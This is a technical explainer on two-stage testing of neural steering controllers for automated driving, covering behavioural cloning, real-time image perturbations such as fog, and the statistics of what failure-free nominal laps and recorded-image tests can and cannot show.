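# Testing neural steering controllers: failure-free normal driving, then unseen conditions injected in real time

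## How a neural steering controller works and how the two-stage test is run

A neural steering controller is a neural network that turns sensor input, usually images from a forward-facing camera, into steering commands. The idea goes back to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, which steered a car on public roads with a network that is tiny by today's standards. In a conventional automated car, separate programs find the lane markings, plan a path and work out how far to turn the wheel. A neural steering controller does all of this in one network, without rules written by engineers. Because there are no such rules to check, evidence about its safety has to come largely from tests.

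One such test has two stages. The testers first let the controller drive in nominal conditions, meaning the road, light and weather in which it was trained and its makers expect it to work, and check that it completes a stated number of runs without leaving the lane. They then alter the camera images while the vehicle drives, adding fog, blur or some other condition absent from the training data, and check whether the vehicle stays in its lane. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used this procedure in *Mind the Gap!* with a 1:16-scale car and its simulated twin. Their controllers were "failure-free in nominal conditions", and they then injected "unknown conditions" in real time. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied the method to a full-size Volkswagen on a public street.

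### Learning from a human driver

Studies of this kind rely heavily on DAVE-2, a design that Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA presented in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). NVIDIA soon renamed it PilotNet, according to *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017). The design is old for the field, but it shows the principle clearly.

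The NVIDIA team put three cameras behind the windshield of a car and recorded video while a person drove, along with the steering angle from the car's internal data network. They stored each steering command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because a car going straight has an infinite turning radius, which a neural network cannot output. The value of 1/r is zero when the car goes straight and changes smoothly from negative for left turns to positive for right turns. Each training example pairs one image with the human's value of 1/r at that moment.

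The network has nine layers. A fixed layer normalises the image, five convolutional layers scan it with small filters that respond to local patterns such as edges, and three fully connected layers reduce the result to one number, the proposed 1/r. About 250,000 adjustable parameters determine that number. Training changes them so as to lower the mean squared error

L = (1/N) Σ (û_i − u_i)²

where u_i is the human's command for image i, û_i is the network's, and N is the number of images. This is behavioural cloning: ordinary supervised learning, with a recorded expert supplying the right answers. Nobody marks the edge of the road in the images. Whatever the network extracts about roads, it extracts because doing so brings its steering closer to the human's. (Later studies often keep the name DAVE-2 and change the layers. The version that Stocco and colleagues tested has three convolutional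 layers and five fully connected ones, so results for "DAVE-2" do not all concern the same network.)

Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few images of a car heading for the verge and few examples of how to get back. Bojarski and colleagues warn that a car trained only on these recordings will slowly drift off the road, so they added the missing images. The left and right cameras supplied some of them because, as NVIDIA explains in a later account, they record what the centre camera would have recorded if the car had stood further to one side. The team made other shifts and rotations by warping the nearest camera's picture, assuming that everything below the horizon is flat ground and everything above it is infinitely far away. This distorts trees, poles and other cars, but they found the distortion tolerable. They paired each altered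 image with a corrected command that would bring the car back to its proper position and heading within two seconds.

By late March 2016 the team had about 72 hours of driving. They sampled the video ten times a second and kept only lane keeping, which leaves at most 2.6 million images before the warping. Even that many images may include few dangerous combinations of conditions, such as fog with a low sun or a wet road with faded markings, because those combinations are rare. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, call it infeasible to collect every representative scenario for training. The 2026 road study adds that adverse weather and sensor noise are hard to collect systematically, and that test datasets often lack them too. Yet the network returns a steering command for any image, including one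 unlike anything in its training set, and the formula for L does not constrain that command.

### The feedback loop

During training, the images come from a human's driving. On the road they come from the network's own. If x_t stands for the car's position and heading at step t, and u_t for the steering command, then

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)

where f describes how the car moves. The camera photographs the road from x_{t+1}, the network turns that photograph into u_{t+1}, and so on around the loop. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the line a human would have driven. The next image is then slightly less like the training images, and the next error may be larger.

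A low value of L is therefore only limited evidence of safety, because L is averaged over the positions the human visited, while safety depends on the positions the controller reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) presented a training method, DAgger, to address this difference. The learner drives, an expert supplies the right command for each state the learner reached, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the method as a way to reduce the mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and the states the learner reaches.

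Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied how large the mismatch can get when outputs vary continuously, as steering does. They constructed a family of control problems in which small disturbances die away by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. If the imitator is also smooth and deterministic and learns only from the expert's recordings, its error in operation exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This is a worst-case theorem, and it does not establish that lane keeping belongs to this family. The researchers also proved that plain behavioural cloning keeps the accumulated error within limits if the expert's recordings spread widely enough over the possible states and the expert's commands correct deviations. Nine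 years earlier, DAVE-2's warped images were a practical attempt at that kind of spread.

The standard measure of how far a car has drifted off its line is the cross-track error, the sideways distance between the vehicle and a reference line such as the lane centre. Stocco and colleagues placed 22 points along the centre of their simulated track and measured the distance from the car to the segment joining the two nearest points. They scaled the result so that −2 and +2 mark the borders of the track, and counted the car as off the road beyond 2.22 on either side.

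A controller can be tested without this loop or with it. In a recorded-image test, the testers feed stored images to the network and compare its commands with a human's or, if the images have been altered, with its own commands on the originals. No vehicle moves, so the network's commands don't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, each command moves the vehicle and so changes the next image. Researchers also call the first kind offline or model-level testing, and the second online or system-level testing.

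A test that uses stored video can still be closed-loop. Bojarski and colleagues used a simulator that played recorded drives, fed each of the network's commands into a model of the car's motion, and warped the next frame to match the car's new position. When the virtual car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention by an imaginary human driver and put the car back.

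### Running the test

The test begins with training the controller only on normal driving conditions. For the small car, Stocco and colleagues drove 30 laps by joystick in the simulator and another 30 on the physical track, staying close to the centreline, and trained separate networks on each set.

Next, each of their controllers drove 50 consecutive nominal laps on its own track. To pass, it had to avoid crashing and keep the cross-track error below the off-road limit in every image. Testers retrain or drop a controller that fails instead of moving it on to the perturbations. The same rule can apply to roads. Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026) describe a software tool for this kind of testing in *PerturbationDrive*. Before ranking perturbations on ten computer-generated roads, they confirmed that the controller could finish every road with unaltered images.

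For the perturbed laps, the testers insert software between the camera and the controller. In a simulator, it intercepts each raw frame, alters it and forwards it to the controller. On the full-size car, a program subscribes to the camera's messages, changes the image and republishes each message with its format and timestamp intact. The driving software needs no modification.

Each image must be altered before the next one arrives. A camera running at 20 frames per second delivers an image every 50 milliseconds, and one running at 30 delivers one every 33.3. If the alteration takes longer, commands arrive late and the car may leave the road for a reason unrelated to how well the network handles fog. Lambertenghi and colleagues call such failures spurious. For their 2025 benchmark, they timed every perturbation beforehand and excluded any that took longer than 33.3 milliseconds, a limit that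 treats the network's own computing time as negligible. The road study set a limit of 33 milliseconds for camera images. Its car drove at 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second, so a 300-millisecond delay would have meant steering by an image taken 1.7 metres back.

Each perturbation comes in intensity levels, usually from 1 to 5, which many papers call severity. The levels need an upper limit, because blacking out the picture would make any controller fail. For PerturbationDrive, three assessors independently strengthened each fixed effect until they could no longer tell from the image how to drive. The maximum level is just below that point, and the range up to it is divided into five equal steps. Leonhard and colleagues also left out of the standard set any transformation that removes the road or turns it upside down. In simulation, their tool starts at a low level and increases it until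 the car fails. On the road, Lambertenghi and colleagues started at level 5 and went down only after a failure. This reduces the driving needed, because they skip the weaker levels if the car gets through at full strength.

Throughout each run the software logs the frames, the commands and the vehicle's path. From the log the testers compute cross-track error and often steering jitter, the average change between one steering command and the next. Jitter catches a car that stays in its lane while sawing at the wheel. (The term is not settled. The 2025 benchmark uses "driving jitter" for a quantity derived from changes in cross-track error.)

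The last step is to classify the outcome. Stocco and colleagues used three classes: the car completes the lap without leaving the track, it leaves the track and recovers, or it leaves and cannot get back. The road study needed finer distinctions among its failures:

- an erratic start, with swings of the wheel so large that the run cannot begin
- understeer, in which the car drifts wide in a bend
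- oversteer, in which it turns too sharply
- departure from the lane on a straight
- collision with something stationary, such as a parked car

### One frame of fog

This example follows one camera image through the control loop. A simulated car travels at 10 metres per second and its camera delivers 20 frames per second, so the car covers half a metre between frames. These figures are invented for illustration. The controller learned to drive in clear weather and has completed its laps in normal conditions without a failure.

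The car is in a right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres, so the correct command is 1/r = 0.02. The simulator renders a clear frame. The testing software intercepts it and applies level 3 fog, which in the 2025 benchmark reduces contrast and saturation. The lane line is fainter but still visible. Suppose the alteration takes 8 of the available 50 milliseconds. The controller receives the foggy image and returns 0.015, instead of the 0.02 it would have returned for the clear one. The simulator turns the wheels by that smaller amount, and the log records both versions of the frame, the command and the car's position.

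The harm from this one frame is negligible. A constant shortfall in curvature, d, over a distance s pushes the car sideways by about ½ds². With d = 0.005 and s = 0.5 metres, that comes to 0.6 millimetres. But the next frame has the same fog, and if the shortfall persists, the car is 0.25 metres off its intended path after one second, 1 metre after two and 2.25 metres after three.

The test is run to find out whether it does persist. The next clear frame would show the road from slightly too far left, and a well-trained controller would respond by steering harder to the right. If the controller still makes that correction in fog, the cross-track error levels off and the car completes the bend, perhaps a little wide. If the fog weakens the correction as well, the car leaves the road. A recorded-image test would have registered the shortfall of 0.005 but could not have distinguished these two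 cases.

### Why the nominal laps are a control

If the car leaves the road in fog, testers can attribute the failure to the fog only if the car passed the same run without it. Otherwise, the bend may have been too sharp for this controller in any weather, the training may have gone badly, or the steering mechanism may be faulty. The nominal laps, like the untreated group in a drug trial, rule out these explanations by showing that the same controller got the same vehicle round the same bend with unaltered images.

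The comparison is valid only to the extent that everything else stays the same, which takes some care with physical vehicles. Stocco and colleagues found that a low battery degraded both the predictions and the driving of their small car, so they recharged the battery whenever its voltage fell below 11.8 volts. On a public street, parked cars move and the light changes, so Lambertenghi and colleagues ran their camera perturbations in rapid succession on the same day. Because the street had no lane markings, they measured cross-track error against a reference region built from three unperturbed runs.

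Ordinary nominal laps run without the software that alters the frames, so a later failure could come from either the altered image or the delay in producing it. The time limit per frame addresses most of this problem. The road study also separately measured the delay that the interception program adds on top of the image processing. The most direct check would be to run more laps with the frames passing through the same software unchanged.

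Even a clean comparison shows only that the perturbation, as the software applied it, caused the failure. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, scatters headlights and leaves moisture on the lens. Simply reducing contrast imitates only part of this, so concluding that a controller that failed with reduced contrast will also fail in fog requires further evidence.

### What counts as unseen

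A condition is unseen only relative to a particular training set. Fog is unseen for a controller trained on laps of an indoor track, but not for the original DAVE-2, because the NVIDIA team collected data in fog, snow and rain, by day and by night. Adding fog to the images of a network like DAVE-2 tests how well it learned a condition it was trained on, rather than how it handles a new one. Nobody can tell which of the two a given test measured without knowing the training data.

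The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which the manufacturer declares that a system is meant to work. It need not match the training data. If the domain includes fog and the training images contain none, a failure in fog is a defect in a product used as intended. If the domain excludes fog, the same failure falls outside what the manufacturer claimed for the steering, and the main concern is whether the car or its driver will notice the fog in time and stop relying on the controller. A network may also have trained on many foggy images and still be declared for clear weather only.

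Component faults, such as an out-of-focus lens or a noisy image sensor, can degrade the image even when the road and weather are nominal. Perturbation libraries mix these faults with weather effects. Lambertenghi and colleagues trace their noise effects to electronic noise and their blur effects mostly to poor camera settings, and they list both alongside snow and fog. The controller receives only pixels, so a blurred frame is the same input whether mist or a loose lens blurred it. The cause matters to whoever has to act on the failure, because a loose lens calls for a diagnostic check or a second camera, while mist calls for more training data or a narrower declaration.

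Some perturbations are unlike anything a driver would meet. The 2025 benchmark includes swapped colour channels and black zigzag lines across the image, and *Mind the Gap!* adds adversarial perturbations, which are patterns computed from a network's parameters to push its steering left or right. All of these perturbations count as unseen because the training data lack them. If a controller fails on zigzag lines, how much that matters on a road depends on whether any real condition triggers the same failure.

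## What a record of failure-free normal driving proves

In a two-stage test, the laps driven in normal conditions serve as a control, and a few clean laps may be enough for that. They are weaker as evidence of safety. Simple arithmetic shows that even 50 laps without leaving the track are only limited evidence that the controller is reliable in normal conditions, and the similarity of the laps to one another usually weakens that evidence further.

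### The limit that follows from n clean runs

Suppose that a controller has the same probability p of failing on every run, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one run does not change the chances on the next. The probability of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. This shrinks quickly when p is large, so a long clean record is a reason to rule out large values of p. The usual convention is to rule out every value under which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The largest value that remains is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

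p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure per run. For 50 clean laps it is 5.8%, or about one lap in 17. For three clean laps it is 63%. (From about 30 runs upwards, 3/n is a good enough approximation.)

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The limit therefore describes how severe the test was, though it is easy to misread as a 95% probability that p is below 5.8%. A controller that leaves the track on one lap in a hundred will complete 50 laps without failure about 60% of the time, so 50 laps are a poor test for that failure rate. Three laps are a poor test for almost any failure rate, since a controller that fails on half its laps still has a one-in-eight chance of passing.

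### The mileage needed for rare events

The same formula becomes discouraging when the failure of interest is a death. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, treated each mile as a run. Traffic in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle does no worse, its makers would need

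n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles would do, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

These are minimums, because they assume no failures. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20% requires 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years with the same hundred cars. The results also depend on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% when it tests components, and at that level the same 50 clean laps give a limit of 1.4% instead of 5.8%.

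The argument is older than the RAND report. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complains that the report mentions neither of its two aerospace predecessors, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, published almost 25 years earlier. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman calls the RAND paper dated because later work has explored the limits of such a calculation. His objection concerns what driving those miles would prove and leaves the mileage figure intact.

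Tests in this field are much smaller. The track that Stocco and colleagues used is 11 metres long, so 50 laps come to 550 metres, about a third of a mile, and take six and a half minutes at the car's top speed of 1.4 metres per second. The 95% limit on the failure rate is then nearly nine departures from the track per mile. Leaving a small indoor track is not a fatal crash, and the researchers did not claim to have measured road safety, but the high limit shows how short a distance the failure-free record covers.

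### When the laps resemble each other

The formula requires that the runs be independent and that p stay constant. Applying the result to future driving also requires that the runs represent the mix of conditions the controller will meet. Repeated laps of one track by one network meet these requirements poorly.

A network with fixed weights normally returns the same command whenever it receives the same image. In a perfectly repeatable simulator, every lap from the same starting point would be identical, so 50 laps would provide no more information than one. A physical car never repeats a lap exactly, because its starting position, its battery and the light all vary a little. But it meets the same four bends every time, and if it can handle them on one lap, it can probably handle them five minutes later. At best, then, the 5.8% limit applies to another lap of the same track under the same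 conditions, not to other roads.

It may be too low even for the same track. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review reasons to expect software failures to cluster. Conditions around a vehicle tend to change gradually, so a vehicle that enters conditions it cannot handle may stay in them for some time and fail repeatedly. They model this as a chain of runs in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous run failed.

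The effect on the limit can be large. If, to invent a figure, a failed lap were followed by another failure nine times in ten, the 95% limit from 50 clean laps would be about 34% instead of 5.8%. Failures would come in streaks averaging ten laps, and the testers might have driven all their laps between two streaks. Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence still supports a conservative claim in some situations, but the testers can't tell from a clean record alone whether they are in one.

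### Bringing in prior evidence

The RAND calculation gives no credit for good design, simulation or earlier verification, and Zhao and colleagues object to that. A Bayesian assessor begins with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, then updates it with the test results. But few people can justify a whole distribution, and when the test contains no failures, the answer depends heavily on the one they choose. Using a ready-made distribution does not solve this problem. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, an earlier version of the work published in 2019, compares the method with two such distributions, including the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For 50 clean laps, the uniform prior gives a limit of 5.7%, almost the same as the classical formula gives.

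Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less. In its basic form, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate already meets a demanding goal ε, and leaves the rest of the distribution open. The method then searches all the distributions compatible with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Let b be the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out exceeding, with b larger than ε. When the test contains no failures, the least favourable distribution puts all of θ at ε itself, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than b is at least

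θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

To compare this with the RAND figure, let b be the US fatality rate and ε a rate a hundred times lower, which is a level of ambition that Zhao and colleagues mention. Solving for the mileage that brings the confidence to 95% gives these values:

| Confidence θ before road testing | Clean miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 22 years |
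| 50% | 273 million | 12.5 years |
| 80% | 144 million | 6.6 years |
| 90% | 69 million | 3.2 years |
| 95% | none | none |

Prior evidence can reduce the required mileage by a factor of four, but only if the makers are already 90% confident, before the car has driven on a public road, that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Someone who is only 50% confident needs almost exactly the RAND mileage. In the bottom row, the driving contributes nothing because the assessor already accepted the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues accept that some reliability targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

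Their best candidate source of prior confidence is a separate safety subsystem, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Such a subsystem can be simple enough not to need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods and use the history of similar systems to estimate how often such verification succeeds. This argument is reasonable for a whole vehicle, but it offers little support for a claim about the steering network itself, and a model car with a camera and a network has no such subsystem.

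The gain in confidence from failure-free laps is modest. An assessor who is 50% confident that a controller fails on no more than one lap in a thousand is therefore at least 50% confident that it fails on no more than one in a hundred. Fifty failure-free laps raise that minimum to 61%, and three raise it to 50.7%.

These calculations still assume independent runs, a finished vehicle and unchanging conditions. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a new software version or a new environment, provided the assessor can justify a belief about how the new failure rate relates to the old one. Salako and Zhao relax the independence assumption and find, unexpectedly, that if the assessor doubts independence and starts with too little confidence, more failure-free runs will eventually lower that confidence.

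A toy example shows how this can happen. Controller A fails on one lap in a hundred, at random. Controller B fails on every lap on one day in five, perhaps because of the light, and completes every lap on the other days. A's chance of completing n laps without a failure is 0.99^n, which falls as n grows, while B's chance of getting through a day is 80%, however many laps the testers add. From the 23rd lap in one day onwards, a clean record is therefore more likely from B than from A, although B is far less reliable. A single isolated failure would have ruled B out, which is why Salako and Zhao find that a record with some failures can inspire more confidence than a perfect one. Testers planning a baseline would therefore do better to drive ten laps on each of five days than 50 on one.

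### How studies have set the baseline

Stocco and colleagues tested three network designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, and trained each once for the simulator and once for the physical car. Each of the six controllers completed its 50 laps. Pooling the 300 laps would lower the limit on the failure rate to 1%, but that limit would apply only to the average of the six controllers, and any one of them could still be failing on several per cent of its laps.

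The researchers also compared laps 1–25 with laps 26–50 to check that they had enough data to characterise each controller. They found no significant difference in the telemetry and called the two halves statistically indistinguishable. But a test can miss a real difference, so a non-significant result does not prove that the halves are the same. To support that claim, they could have named in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then checked whether the data excluded anything larger. The reported statistical power above 0.8 helps somewhat, but it comes from an F-test, while the p-value comes from a Mann–Whitney test. Even complete agreement between the halves would show only that the car drove steadily, not that the laps were independent, since 50 near-copies of one lap would also agree.

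Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) used a more informative design in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. They trained a small network to keep a simulated Cessna on a taxiway, using one image per second from a camera on the wing. They then ran 400 simulations, 100 in each of four cloud conditions. Each began at a random time between 9 am and 3 pm, with the aircraft up to 5 metres off the centreline and up to 20 degrees off the correct heading. After 20 seconds every aircraft was within about 1 metre of the centreline. For 400 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.75%. This limit has a clear meaning because the researchers drew the starting conditions at random from stated ranges, and it applies only to those ranges at that one airport. Julian and colleagues warn that success in nominal conditions does not mean the controller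 will always perform correctly, since real taxiways have skid marks, puddles and spots of paint.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, ran three laps for each combination of network, road and condition in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used a highway and an arterial road, and counted a lap as failed if any part of the car left its lane. Three laps hardly count as statistical evidence, but the researchers report that the repetition helped them find many errors in their own procedure.

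| Study | Clean nominal runs per controller | What the testers varied between runs | 95% limit if the runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and colleagues | 400 | start position, heading, time of day, cloud | 0.75% |
| Stocco and colleagues | 50 | nothing by design | 5.8% |
| Ghalan and colleagues | 3 per road and condition | nothing by design | 63% |

A count of clean runs also does not show how close the controller came to failing. In the CARLA study, the car could drift 2.19 feet from the lane centre before its side crossed the line. One highway network, trained on clear weather, fog, night and low sun, drifted at most 0.37 feet in fog. The arterial network trained on the same conditions drifted the full 2.19 feet in low sun. Both results count as passes under nominal conditions. Reporting the largest cross-track error beside the verdict takes no extra effort and would show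 the difference between them.

### Choosing the controller that passes

Testers retrain or drop controllers that fail the nominal laps, so the controllers they report on are a selected group. Ghalan and colleagues, for example, kept adding training rounds until each network drove within the limit, on the same route where they later tested it. This is sound practice for an experiment that needs a working controller to perturb, but it makes the laps weaker evidence of reliability, because a process that repeats until a controller passes will sometimes stop at one that passed by luck.

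Suppose that every candidate controller fails on 5% of its laps. Each then has about an 8% chance of completing 50 laps without a failure. If the testers train ten candidates, there is a 55% chance that at least one will do so, even though it is no better than the rest. Testers can correct for this by selecting a controller on one set of laps, driving it on a fresh set, and reporting only the results from the fresh set. The report should also state how many candidates were rejected.

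### Simulators that do not repeat themselves

Two simulated runs with the same network, road and starting point should have the same outcome. Ghalan and colleagues remark that this takes work in CARLA, because it runs on a game engine built for smooth graphics. They fixed the simulator's time step, made each steering command take effect at the moment the network issued it, and switched off the background loading of texture detail. Without such precautions, a command might take effect slightly later on one lap than on another, and a controller near its limit might pass once and then fail when the run was repeated.

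Repeating laps can expose this kind of instability, but three laps are likely to catch only frequent failures. If a run fails half the time, three laps will include at least one failure in seven cases out of eight. If it fails one time in ten, that drops to 27% of cases. In the second stage of the test, a failure in fog after one clean nominal lap may be due to the simulator rather than the fog, so testers who can't guarantee repeatability need several nominal laps and several in fog.

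Once testers have removed the randomness, they learn nothing more about the controller by repeating the same lap. To learn more, they have to vary the tests deliberately, for example with random starting positions, as in the taxiing study.

### One network on one road

A neural network's final weights depend partly on chance, since training begins from random values. To examine how much this matters on the arterial road, Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more networks for all four conditions, in two widths with eight random seeds each. They had registered this plan in advance. The networks drove 83 laps in total, and none of the sixteen passed. Every network that reached the fog test failed it.

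The pass mark was stricter than the one for the main results, so the sixteen networks might have done better in the original test. Still, a pass should not be treated as a property of the training method. The zero-failure formula also applies to zero passes. With none in sixteen, the 95% upper limit on the share of such networks that would meet the stricter standard is 17%. Independence is a more reasonable assumption here than it is for laps, because the researchers trained each network separately. Anyone who retrains a controller, even with the same data and code, should therefore repeat its nominal laps.

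A pass on one road does not carry over to another either. The arterial in the CARLA study has longer straight stretches than the highway, but its tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway. For clear weather alone, a network with 5,152 neurons was enough on the highway. On the arterial, the researchers needed a larger input image to get a pass, and the clear-weather network has 50,944 neurons.

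The 2025 benchmark by Lambertenghi and colleagues gives a similar reason for caution. In its first experiment, DAVE-2 completed all ten test roads with unaltered images, in both simulators. In the second, the researchers trained another DAVE-2 on an automatic controller's driving instead of a human's and tested it on new roads, some of them very different from the training roads. It completed only 64% of them in nominal weather. One further round of training (fine-tuning) on perturbed images from two other roads raised this to 78%. The paper gives the number of test roads as 15, but its percentages and failure counts fit 14, with nine completed and five failed before fine-tuning, and eleven completed and three failed after.

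Both the network and the roads changed, so the drop from 100% to 64% does not show how new roads alone would affect one controller. Luck is unlikely to explain the drop, because a controller that fails on five roads in 14 would complete ten such roads in a row only about 1% of the time. Either the new roads were harder or the second network was worse, and the clean record on the first ten roads did not indicate either.

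## Tests on recorded images and why they cannot replace driving

After a controller completes its nominal laps, the easiest way to test it under an unseen condition is to use recorded images, without driving the car. Testers add fog or blur to frames from an earlier drive and usually score the network's commands by their mean squared error, which is also the training loss.

### DeepTest

A well-known early example is DeepTest, a tool that Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built to find steering errors automatically. They tried it on Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public steering contest run by Udacity, an online school.

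Images with synthetic fog have no recorded human steering command to compare with the network's, because nobody drove in those conditions. Tian and colleagues assumed that steering should barely change when only the weather does. A bend has the same radius in rain as in sunshine, so the human's command for the clear frame can serve as the right answer for the rainy one. The assumption is reasonable for lane keeping, where fog is a reason to slow down rather than to steer differently. It doesn't hold for every alteration. The right command is hard to define for a frame rotated by 30 degrees, for example, and the researchers filtered out such cases before counting errors.

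No network matches a human exactly, so DeepTest allows some tolerance. It reports an error when

(û′_i − u_i)² > λ · MSE

where u_i is the human's command for the original frame i, û′_i is the network's command for the altered frame, MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered frames, and λ is a number that the testers choose. With λ = 5, the tool reported 6,339 errors, of which the researchers judged 130 to be false alarms when they checked by hand. Almost two-thirds of the total came from one network, Rambo, in fog.

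These counts depend heavily on λ. For fog, the total across the three networks falls from 9,018 at λ = 1 to 2,801 at λ = 10. For simple alterations such as blur and brightness, it falls from 23,391 to 3. Nothing about the road or the car determines the right value of λ. A network that steers badly in clear weather also gets a wider tolerance than one that steers well.

Even the size of the tolerance in degrees is uncertain. Tian and colleagues give Chauffeur's mean squared error as 0.06, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so λ = 5 would allow an error of 13.7 degrees. But *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) lists Udacity's figure for Chauffeur, 0.058, as the root mean squared error, which would make the tolerance 3.2 degrees.

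Tian and colleagues describe many of the errors as potentially fatal. Their study involved no driving, real or simulated, so this is a conjecture about what the errors would have caused.

### How equal errors lead to different places

A short calculation shows why an average over frames is a poor guide to what happens next. Suppose a car travels at speed v with its front wheels off by a constant angle Δδ, in radians. Let L be its wheelbase, the distance between the axles (not the training loss, as earlier).

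1. The car turns too fast or too slowly by vΔδ/L radians per second, so after t seconds its heading is off by vΔδt/L.
2. A car with that heading error moves sideways at v times the error, or v²Δδt/L.
3. Adding up the sideways speed over T seconds gives the offset:

y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

Ghalan and colleagues derive this formula for their simulated Tesla, which has a wheelbase of 3.005 metres and drives at 8.94 metres per second (20 mph). With T set to 1.85 seconds, a steady error of 1 degree (0.01745 radians) moves the car 0.79 metres sideways. The car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side, so it leaves its lane after about 1.7 seconds. At twice the speed, the offset after the same time would be four times as large.

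If the 1-degree error instead changes sign every 0.2 seconds, the heading repeatedly drifts off by 0.6 degrees and comes back to straight. After 1.85 seconds the car is about 0.09 metres off its line. Both controllers have a mean squared error of 1 square degree, but only the one with the steady error has left the lane. Ranking them by steering jitter would put them in the wrong order, because the steady error adds no jitter.

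Averaging over a long recording can also hide a short failure. A 5-degree error that lasts two seconds would push this car 4.6 metres sideways, but in a ten-minute recording it adds only 0.083 square degrees to the mean squared error, about as much as a constant error of 0.3 degrees.

The formula assumes that the controller makes no correction. Recorded frames cannot reveal whether it would make one, because they go on showing the road from where the human drove. (Ghalan and colleagues use the formula to set a steering tolerance, which comes up again under formal verification.)

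### The same scenarios, tested both ways

Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often the two kinds of test disagree. Their 2019 paper, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, compared two networks, and the 2021 study added a third. The three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from the Udacity contest and were trained on real road footage. The researchers ran them in PreScan, a commercial simulator, on 90 scenarios that varied 32 attributes, such as the road's shape, the weather and the lane markings. Together, the scenarios included every pair of attribute values at least once.

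Each scenario had two versions. In the recorded-image version, the simulator produced a sequence of frames with the correct steering angle for each, and the network passed if its average absolute error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop version, the network steered the car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

| Network | Passed both | Passed on images, failed driving | Failed on images, passed driving | Failed both |
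|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Tests on recorded images and driving tests disagree in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios, and almost always because the controller passes on the images but fails when driving. In one case the steering error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

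The recorded-image test looks worse in the totals than in these percentages. The networks failed in driving in 83% of all 270 runs, and in 77% of the 194 runs that passed on images. A pass on images was therefore almost no reassurance. A failure on images was more informative, since 74 of the 76 runs that failed on images also failed in driving. Ul Haq and colleagues claim in their abstract that large prediction errors "always" led to safety violations, but the table has two exceptions, which they attribute to short roads that ended before the car could drift further.

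Part of the disagreement between image tests and driving tests may come from a lenient pass threshold. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5 degrees as the steering error that would move a car 1 metre off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. If the angle refers to the front wheels, the formula above gives about 3.7 metres for a car with the Tesla's wheelbase. An error of 2.5 degrees in the car's heading would give 1 metre, which may explain the figure. A stricter threshold would have caught some of the 150 runs that passed on images and failed in driving, although they report that halving it does not change their conclusion.

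But tightening the threshold to about 0.7 degrees to match the formula would make all three networks fail on the contest's own unaltered test footage, where their errors average 0.9, 1.4 and 1.0 degrees. Some of that error is presumably harmless wobble, which an average of absolute errors counts in full.

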